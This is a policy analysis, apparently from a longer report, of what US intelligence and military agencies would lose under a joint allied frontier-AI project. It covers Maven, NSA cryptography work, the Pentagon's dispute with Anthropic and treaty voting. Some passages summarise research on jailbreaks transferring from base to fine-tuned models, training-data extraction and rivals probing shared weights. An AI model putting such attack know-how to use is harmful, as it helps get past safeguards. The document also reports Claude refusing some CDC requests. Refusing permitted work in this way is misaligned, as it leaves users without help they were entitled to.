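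With equal stocks, the state gains if closing a hole is worth more to it than keeping one. If the state has 200 flaws and its rival 100, closing a hole has to be worth more than twice as much. If owners install only half the patches in time, it has to be worth more than four times as much. (The sum also assumes that the state patches its own copies of the 200 flaws before the rival can use them.)

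States with few secrets and many exposed networks gain the most. Most of the eight allies in the Forethought plan are probably in this position, with Britain the clearest exception. The United States is harder to judge, because it probably holds one of the largest stocks of secrets but, as the Chinese intrusions show, also has a great deal to protect. The answer may depend on who makes the assessment. The NSA would bear the loss of secrets directly, and although it also defends military systems, much of the benefit would go to hospitals, banks and power companies. A government that asked only its cyber agency would therefore probably get too pessimistic an answer.

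In an allied project, only allies would share the model, and the rival would still be searching with its own. But an ally can also spoil a secret by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. If eight allies all find the same 160 flaws, and each independently reports a random quarter of them, only about 16 of the 160 go unreported. The state would then have about 56 secrets left, including the 40 that no ally found, before counting anything the rival finds for itself. The allies could agree not to report each other's secrets, but they would have to show one another their lists to do so.

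The Pentagon has a good answer to the argument from repair, because allies can get much of the benefit without a joint project. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for restricted access to Mythos, partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, according to WinBuzzer. Allied companies can repair their systems this way while the model stays under American control. But their access is less secure than a treaty right, as the United States showed when it briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos that summer.

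Glasswing also weakens the Pentagon's case. If companies are already finding and repairing flaws on this scale, they will fix some of those the NSA keeps secret whether or not anyone sets up a joint project. An assessor should count only the losses the joint project would add.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If somebody finds a weakness in the mathematics, no patch can remove it, and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another one, which can take years. Messages that an agency recorded before the switch stay exposed, so knowing about a weakness early is valuable even if everyone later switches.

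In private conversations that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. It urged operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

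The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper's anonymous sources described the request as weeks old. Two anonymous sources then told Reuters that Google had also paused, and one of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that the NSA did not respond to a request for comment. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

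In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries but did not mention a pause. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

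The companies also cited an argument against slowing down. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes between disclosing a discovery carefully and not making it at all. She supports the first, especially when people need time to prepare a defence, and welcomes closer work between AI companies and security agencies. She opposes the second. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

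Her argument is strong if rivals can make the same discoveries themselves. The joint statement partly supports this, since two companies found weaknesses separately, though not necessarily the same ones. Delay also gives rivals time to catch up. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that estimate is right, and Chinese companies kept working on the problem, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead.

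The argument is weaker if a rival would have to steal the discovery, because a laboratory that doesn't do the research has nothing on the subject to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. Nobody outside the companies and agencies knows enough about the findings to say which danger is greater.

The NSA might want the weaknesses for itself. Its public warning counts against this, because it urged people to abandon the methods when it could have gone on reading messages that used them. But according to Geo News, the agency is also considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result, which would help it attack as well as defend.

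### What the request implies for foreign partners

The NSA did tell its closest ally about the discovery, through classified channels, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC. He called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the affected algorithms, and said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). British and Australian agencies joined the Americans in urging a faster move to post-quantum methods (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). So the NSA is willing to tell allies about a dangerous finding, as long as it chooses which allies and when. The public record doesn't show how much of the method it gave them.

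A joint project would take away some of that choice. Four of the eight allies in the Forethought plan are outside the Five Eyes, and a rule of equal access would give them such findings too. The NSA seems to be moving the other way. One rule it is considering would require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. A project with staff from nine countries could hardly work under such a rule.

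The NSA would also lose influence over which models are released. VandeHei reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Under the Forethought plan, the United States could still block a release, but the NSA would probably have to explain its reasons to other governments, or ask Washington to vote no without giving reasons.

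The hardest problem is that sharing a model gives up more control than sharing a finding. The NSA can choose to tell Britain about one weakness and Germany about another. But a partner with enough compute and the weights of a model that can find such weaknesses can look for them without asking the NSA. Training the model to refuse may not help, since the partner could fine-tune the refusals away.

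The project could keep the weights secure and let members use the model only through its own servers, with filters that block code-breaking. This would address much of the NSA's worry about partners. But the filters would also stop the NSA from using the model for code-breaking, so it would surely ask for an exception. The other members would then have to decide whether to allow one or demand the same for themselves.

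## Judging what intelligence analysts and weapons programmes would lose

Analysts and military planners use frontier models to read, sort and write faster. A good translation is still useful when an ally can make one too, so these users lose less from sharing a model than an agency that depends on secret software flaws does. They also worry that a partner might work out what an agency is looking for from its queries, or recover secret data that the agency used to adapt the model. A rival with the same weights might learn how to mislead systems built on them. A state that runs its own copy on isolated computers avoids most of the danger to its queries and data. But isolation doesn't stop anyone from studying the weights, and handing out copies makes theft more likely.

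### Which military systems need a frontier model

When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, intelligence analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers trained software to spot objects of interest and alert the analysts, but it could do little beyond recognising things in images. Narrow systems like this usually need far less compute than a frontier model, so they would probably fall below the Forethought plan's threshold for approval.

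Maven has grown a great deal since. The data company Palantir built the current version, the Maven Smart System, which puts radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on a single map. The system also suggests which unit and weapon could hit a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, became part of Maven in late 2024. Officers could then ask for a list of missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance, and get a new list minutes after the system had processed the damage reports.

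A joint project could therefore take away the part of Maven that reads reports and drafts plans but leave the part that spots trucks in drone video working. Other military uses divide in a similar way.

| Task | Kind of model | If the state lost frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating and summarising intercepts | General | Slower work, or reliance on older models |
| Sorting drone and satellite images | Mostly narrow | Little change |
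| Drafting intelligence assessments | General | Analysts write more themselves |
| Planning strikes and ranking targets | General models using the output of narrow ones | Planners keep the map but lose some speed |
| Steering drones | Mostly narrow | Little change in flight, slower development |
| Missile defence | Narrow for tracking, perhaps general for planning | Little change to interception |

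This division is partly guesswork, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which models its systems use. ChinaTechNews, for example, calls AI critical to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, without naming the kind of AI. A defender has only minutes to stop a warhead, and tracking software has to react in fractions of a second, which suits small specialised programs better than a large general model. The division may also shift as general models get better at interpreting images.

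### How far the Pentagon has built frontier models in

In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to adopt AI faster (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not add limits. He also let the Pentagon's AI office order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refused would have to justify it within seven days.

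Hegseth named seven projects to set the pace. One develops AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) for work from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend.

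These orders would be hard to reconcile with the Forethought plan. Meeting the 30-day target would depend on other governments' votes, and the plan's promise to respect every country's sovereignty would permit less than "any lawful use". But Hegseth was not writing about joint projects, so the objection is an inference from his orders, and he also wanted to draw on allies' capabilities and investments. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, came closer to stating an objection in September, when he answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). But he was objecting to a slowdown, which a joint project need not involve.

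The Pentagon at first missed its own 30-day target. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying in April that military users were getting the newest Gemini model eight weeks after commercial customers. In August, according to ChinaTechNews, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official was responding to criticism that the Pentagon was too slow, and the article does not specify which network received the model.

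GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and gives staff access to commercial models. In a September speech, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million out of 3 million people had used it and that about half a million were using generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The daily figure is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, which gave a figure of 1.5 million daily users in June. Whichever figure is right, much of the use is office work such as job descriptions and reports to Congress, so losing the platform would frustrate many staff but would not deprive the military of weapons.

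Maven matters more to the fighting. It grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and on 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of September (The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

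*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Going back is hard because the old systems fall out of use and staff forget how to work them. *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports a former senior defence official's warning that making Maven the single platform for command would lock the military in for a decade. But the military would then depend more on Palantir's software than on any one frontier model. When the Pentagon barred Anthropic, it recruited OpenAI and others to take over the company's role, and on 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to supply classified networks (SOAA, *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*). The Pentagon could not switch suppliers in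 this way if a joint project became the only source of frontier models.

### What the war with Iran shows

The best evidence of operational use comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Soufan Center (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations before the first strikes. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He later gave the period as 38 days, or about 340 a day.

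That figure counts the targets American forces hit, whether or not AI found them, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have hit without AI. Stanley's claims about speed also vary. In the same statement, he said the systems had cut targeting "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise it from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different steps, but he didn't explain.

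Other officials described a more modest role for AI. A spokesman for Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on checking and higher-level analysis, according to a Bloomberg story in Jewish World Review. Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's commander, said humans would always make the final decision on whether to shoot (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). A former defence official who watched a video of Stanley demonstrating Maven complained that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

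Faster targeting can still be inaccurate. On the first day an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that officials blamed outdated maps and that it is unclear whether AI played a part. The Pentagon can credibly argue that it would lose speed in combat without AI. But the public evidence doesn't show how much of that speed comes from frontier models and how much from the narrow detectors and the shared map, and a joint project would affect only the frontier models.

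Outsiders may find it harder to learn more. In November the Pentagon declined to confirm who was running Maven. It had already renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of the leadership from the office's website (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### What procurement records reveal about China's military

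China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish nothing like Stanley's testimony, so researchers rely on notices to suppliers and papers by military engineers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but the PLA, like the Pentagon, also bought from civilian organizations, including many private companies and universities.

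*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Only one mentioned Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. This is the developers' own figure, and it measures the speed of the assessments, not their quality. Tenders show only what a unit wanted to buy, and classified purchases don't appear in them. The records establish that the PLA wants frontier models for planning, but not how far it uses them in operations.

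In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Llama, an American model that Meta lets anyone download, to answer military questions. The PLA's rivals can download and study the same weights, just as American analysts can study DeepSeek's published models. The PLA may have judged this risk tolerable, or it may have had nothing better. In either case, no treaty could recall the copies it already has.

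### What a partner could learn from queries

Suppose an agency asks a model on a joint project's servers to translate forty phone calls in the dialect of one valley. Anyone who can read the logs learns which phones the agency is tapping and which valley interests it. The queries may reveal more than the answers, because they contain the raw intelligence.

Encryption could hide the content of an agency's queries from other members, but not how heavily the agency was using the system. Stanley testified that daily AI data consumption rose eightfold in support of the Iran campaign. If a similar rise had begun a week before the attack, on servers that other governments helped to run, someone who saw only the usage figures might have guessed that something was coming. An agency could disguise the peaks by constantly sending meaningless queries, but this would waste compute, and Stanley told the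 September conference that the Pentagon didn't have enough of it.

Intelligence agencies need to keep secrets from allies as well as rivals. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Germany would be a founding member under the Forethought plan, and an American agency could hardly send intercepts from Berlin to servers that Germany partly owned.

Still, the Pentagon shares some of its work when the purpose suits it. Stanley described a digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union all use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. The other partners presumably see much of what American staff do there. The realistic objection is to a system that doesn't let an agency choose which queries its partners might see.

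An agency that runs its own copy of the model on isolated computers can choose whether to disclose its queries, because they never leave the building. It can still reveal something about its work when it asks for help. If the model keeps misreading one kind of intercept, somebody has to describe the problem to the engineers who can fix it.

The United States already plans to work this way. Harper reports that Mazol said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes, which are even more restricted. The objection is therefore strong against the Forethought plan if its "paid access" means using the project's servers, but weak against Belfield's plan, which could give licensed agencies their own copies.

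An agency that insists on physically separate data centres may have to wait longer for each new model. The Google executive quoted by Nextgov said the company could get its newest software approved faster because it did not use such data centres for government customers.

### Whether a model can give away secret data

A model can memorise some of its training examples word for word, including those used to fine-tune it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages that it might have memorised. They found that 604 were exact copies from its training data, some with people's names and contact details. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but later work by the same group found that larger models memorise more. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing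 repeated passages from the data before training.

A model that never repeats a sentence from its training data might still reveal more than an intelligence agency would want. If it is very good at recognising one type of Chinese radar, whoever tests it can infer that the United States has good recordings of that radar. Stanley wants to tune models on this sort of material, including the equipment of forces in the Pacific and dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern communications. Hegseth's order to open up the department's data would give developers more of it.

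A joint project creates this danger only if members tune models on its servers or hand the results back. The Pentagon probably wouldn't do either. Harper reports that, according to Mazol, the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It would presumably be no more willing to do so in an international data centre. Mazol is asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

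According to Stanley, the largest of these would draw at least 100 megawatts and train models on "national scale classified datasets". The Forethought plan sets the threshold for approval at 10^27 operations. As a rough guide, assume that 100 megawatts powers 50,000 chips and their cooling, and that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they would perform 5×10^19 operations a second and take about 230 days to reach the threshold. One centre could therefore train a substantial classified model without the project's approval, but a longer run, or one that linked several centres, would need it.

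Isolation protects the data only as long as nobody steals the computer. Stanley also plans portable data centres that can work offline on trucks, on ships and even in backpacks. An enemy that captured one might recover the tuned weights, along with any secrets they contain. National programmes run this risk too, but a shared model might make it worse, because an enemy that already had the original weights could compare the two sets and see what the tuning had changed.

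### What a rival could do with the same weights

A rival that holds the weights can test the model in private. It could describe its own forces to the model, ask which targets to strike first, and then move them or build decoys. The answers would be a rough guide at best, because the other side's actual choices would also depend on secret intelligence, private tuning and the officers who choose among the options. The rival could also search for inputs that make the model fail, such as wording that leads it to skip a document in a summary. The same inputs might also work on the version inside the other side's system.

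Experiments suggest that attacks developed on a language model would often work on fine-tuned versions of it. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks worked better on the tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models did, even when the attacker had no access to the tuned versions. The attacks were meant to make chatbots answer harmful requests, and an intelligence agency would worry more about a model that misreads evidence. But the result does indicate that tuned models inherit weaknesses from the original.

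Image recognition has a related problem that doesn't require a shared model. Developers can harden these systems by training them on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In tests on 36 model designs, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks developed on hardened models fooled other models more often than attacks developed on ordinary ones did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between hardened ones, even across different designs. Two militaries that harden their imagery software in the usual way may therefore end up with similar weak points.

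There is also evidence that private tuning can help protect a model from attack. *TransferBreaker* (2026) examines speech recognition when an attacker has the public model but not the private version tuned from it. Training the private version on attacks built against the public one protected it substantially better than standard hardening. In *Snare* (2026), a defensive form of fine-tuning made attacks developed on the original language models ineffective against the adapted ones. An agency could use such methods on a shared model without revealing its data, although a rival that guessed which defence the agency was using could look for ways around it.

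In most of these experiments, the attackers could alter the model's input exactly as they liked. An army hiding a truck has to paint a pattern on the real vehicle, and the pattern may fail in bad weather or from an odd angle. Text is easier to manipulate, because a rival can plant documents or send messages that it expects the other side to intercept. So the models that process intercepts are probably more exposed than the ones that detect trucks, and they are also the ones a joint project is more likely to supply.

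Rivals can already learn a lot about American models without the weights. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger one's answers as training examples. In 2023 a Stanford team imitated a stronger model's ability to follow instructions for about $600. But a distilled model has different weights from the original, so it would probably be a poorer guide to the original's weak points. Tan and colleagues found that attacks on a model worked best when they were developed on the original model it came from. A joint project that let a rival have the weights would therefore still add to the danger.

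Elbaum thinks the Pentagon should instead get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, and then keep tuning them on new data from the field. A project that promised its members equal access would rule out such exclusive access. But this is one analyst's recommendation, and the Pentagon has not made it a condition for cooperation.

Isolating computers does not stop a rival from studying its own copy of the weights. It may also delay repairs, because somebody has to carry each fix to every isolated network and test it there.

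Isolation can also make it easier for a rival to steal the weights. To run a model on its own computers, an agency needs all the weights, and the other members will probably ask for them too. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing its copy to spies in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft within five years is then about 10% with one holder and about 60% with nine. The 2% is invented, but for any plausible figure the risk rises steeply with the number of holders. Forethought's scheme for splitting the encrypted weights wouldn't help once nine agencies each had a working copy.

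The project could limit the risk by giving isolated copies only to the United States, which has the most secret work to protect and already guards most of the leading models. The other eight members would then have to send their queries to servers that someone else could monitor.

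## Testing whether a state could lose its AI in a crisis

A state that runs its AI on other people's servers also has to worry that they will cut it off when it needs the AI most. This objection describes a sequence, and the state is in serious trouble only if every step happens:

1. The state relies on the shared system for work that can't wait, and has let its alternatives lapse.
2. A war or dispute begins in which its partners want something different from what it wants.
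3. The partners are able and willing to withhold permission, updates or compute.
4. The state can't install a substitute before the crisis is over.

A state could lose its AI in a crisis if its allies oppose the war it is fighting, or if it is quarrelling with them. Allies who support the war have little reason to refuse access.

The effect also depends on what the partners withhold. If the model runs on shared servers, they can stop it at once by refusing permission or compute. Refusing updates works slowly, because a state with its own copy of the weights keeps the same model and loses ground only as its rivals' models improve. If China is six months or less behind, an American copy frozen at the start of a war might stay ahead of the best Chinese models for up to six months. By comparison, the American strikes on Iran that Stanley described took 38 days.

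The last step depends on timing. If a state needs R days to install a replacement and gets N days' notice, it has no replacement for R − N days, or for the whole war if the war is shorter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon chose to give up the frontier model it relied on most. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use allowed intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

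In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

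Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The war with Iran began on 28 February, and the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's model in the opening weeks.

Hegseth was talking about Anthropic, but he nearly stated the objection to a joint project's voting rules. Anthropic had only a contract clause, while an international board that controlled deployment would give foreign governments an actual veto.

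The law that Lin considered defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might try to disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, one before Lin in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

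Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Nobody disputed that once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down that copy, or read what users typed. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that the government could not trust the company.

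In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This version of the objection doesn't depend on a secret off switch, and it applies best to a joint project, whose members would reserve such control by design.

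Two small incidents worried the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software supplier, nobody tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. If one executive's question worried these officials, a board on which eight other governments can ask questions would alarm them much more.

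The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply-chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

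The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. Lin dealt mainly with whether Anthropic could switch off a model after it was installed, and it couldn't. Katsas was also worried about what the model might refuse to do on its own because of how its developer trained it. Something like this happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

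Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". That worry applies equally to the American models that replaced Claude, so by itself it is no reason to prefer a national supplier to a joint project. Who sets the model's constraints matters more. Under the Forethought plan, setting them would be a major decision for all the members, whereas the Pentagon can ask an American company for a version trained to its own needs.

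### How long the replacement took

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove them from weapons and control software by the same date. Within a month the contractors were told they could ignore that instruction for now, according to ChinaTechNews. It is unclear whether this was because the work was behind schedule or because the lawsuits had made officials cautious. The ban was also narrower than it sounded, since government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

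On 10 September, 189 days after the order, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether by 5 October.

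Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had pushed for the ban. An official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models that replaced Claude on classified systems.

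On these figures, R was about 190 days for most of the classified work and N was 180, so the gap was about 10 days. With no notice, the gap would have covered all 38 days of strikes on Iran. Maven moved sooner, but even if "months ago" meant the start of May, that was 63 days after Trump's order. A substitute on the market is therefore little use in a short war unless the military has already installed it. Michael similarly concluded that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

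If a joint project took over all frontier training, its members would have no other supplier, and R would become the time needed to train a new model or switch to an old one. The Forethought plan reduces this problem slightly because it leaves training runs below 10^27 operations unrestricted. A member could keep a smaller national model in reserve, provided it paid for one and its staff practised using it.

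The dispute is good evidence about the Pentagon's reliance on an AI supplier and its ability to replace one. It doesn't test whether a partner would refuse to help in a war, because Anthropic kept supplying the Pentagon and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to other suppliers. An American company also has less freedom to refuse than an ally such as Germany, because Washington can compel the company under the Defense Production Act but has no such law for an ally.

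### The June halt to foreign access

Allies of the United States did lose access in June 2026, when the American government ordered a halt to foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treated the order as a sign that Washington had no settled way of making such decisions. The ban covered foreigners generally, including some of the people who had invented Mythos, according to ChinaTechNews. That month Anthropic was also offering Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries for repairing their software, so some may have lost access almost as soon as they got it.

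The order also disrupted American work. On 24 June DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits. The government later lifted the restrictions, ending what CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* called a "weekslong dispute", but it kept the power to impose them again.

For an allied defence ministry, this is direct evidence for the third step, because a friendly government was able and willing to withhold a frontier model without a war prompting it. Nobody has shown that an allied military operation suffered, perhaps because few allied forces had yet built anything important on these models. A similar halt in 2030 could do much more damage.

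A joint project could lose access to its models as the inventors did. If it had staff from nine countries and half its data centres in the United States, it could not work under an American order that barred foreigners from its models. To prevent this, the treaty would have to take precedence over American export controls, and Congress would have to agree to that.

The NSA's experience counts against a common assumption in the objection that a national supply is secure. The NSA belongs to the government that issued the order, works in the same country as the developer and had its own exception from the Pentagon's ban, yet parts of it still lost the model. An assessor should compare a joint project with this record, not with a national supply that never fails.

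A single government made the decision and reversed it, so we can't infer from the episode how a board would behave. A board might have been slower to cut anyone off, but also slower to restore access.

### An American request in wartime

Suppose the United States is at war in the Pacific, the project has just finished training a new model, and the Pentagon wants to use it within days. Under the rules MacAskill proposed, models that the project has already deployed would need no new vote. The United States would therefore risk losing only the new model's improvement over the old one, as long as nobody switched off the data centres.

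Deploying the new model is a major decision, so under the summary version of the Forethought plan it needs two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. If investors have bought all the shares and all the shares carry votes, the United States (52%) and the other eight founders (15% combined) hold 67% of the votes, only a third of a point above the threshold. If one ally with an average share refuses, the remaining founders have 65.1% and need about 1.5 points from outside the founding group.

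The Iraq war of 2003 gives a rough idea of how the founders might divide. Britain and Australia joined the invasion, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supported it politically. Germany, Canada and New Zealand did not support it. With the United States, that makes six founders in favour, the minimum needed to pass the count of members. The request would still fail on votes without support from outside the founding group. The United States and five allies with average shares have 61.4% of the votes, so they would need another 5.3 points from the other countries and investors, which hold 33%. If China had accepted MacAskill's invitation to invest, it might hold some of those votes, and in a Pacific war it might vote on whether a model could be used against it.

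(Supporting a war isn't the same as supporting the use of a particular model in it. Some governments that opposed the invasion might still have voted yes to avoid a breach with Washington.)

Even a successful vote could take too long. The draft treaty has no emergency procedure and no deadline for voting. In early 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case of war with Iraq, and France, Germany and Belgium delayed the decision for about a month. The other members bypassed France by moving the question to a committee where it had no seat. NATO works by consensus, so blocking is easier there than it would be under MacAskill's rules, but the request was also much milder than asking allies to release a new military tool.

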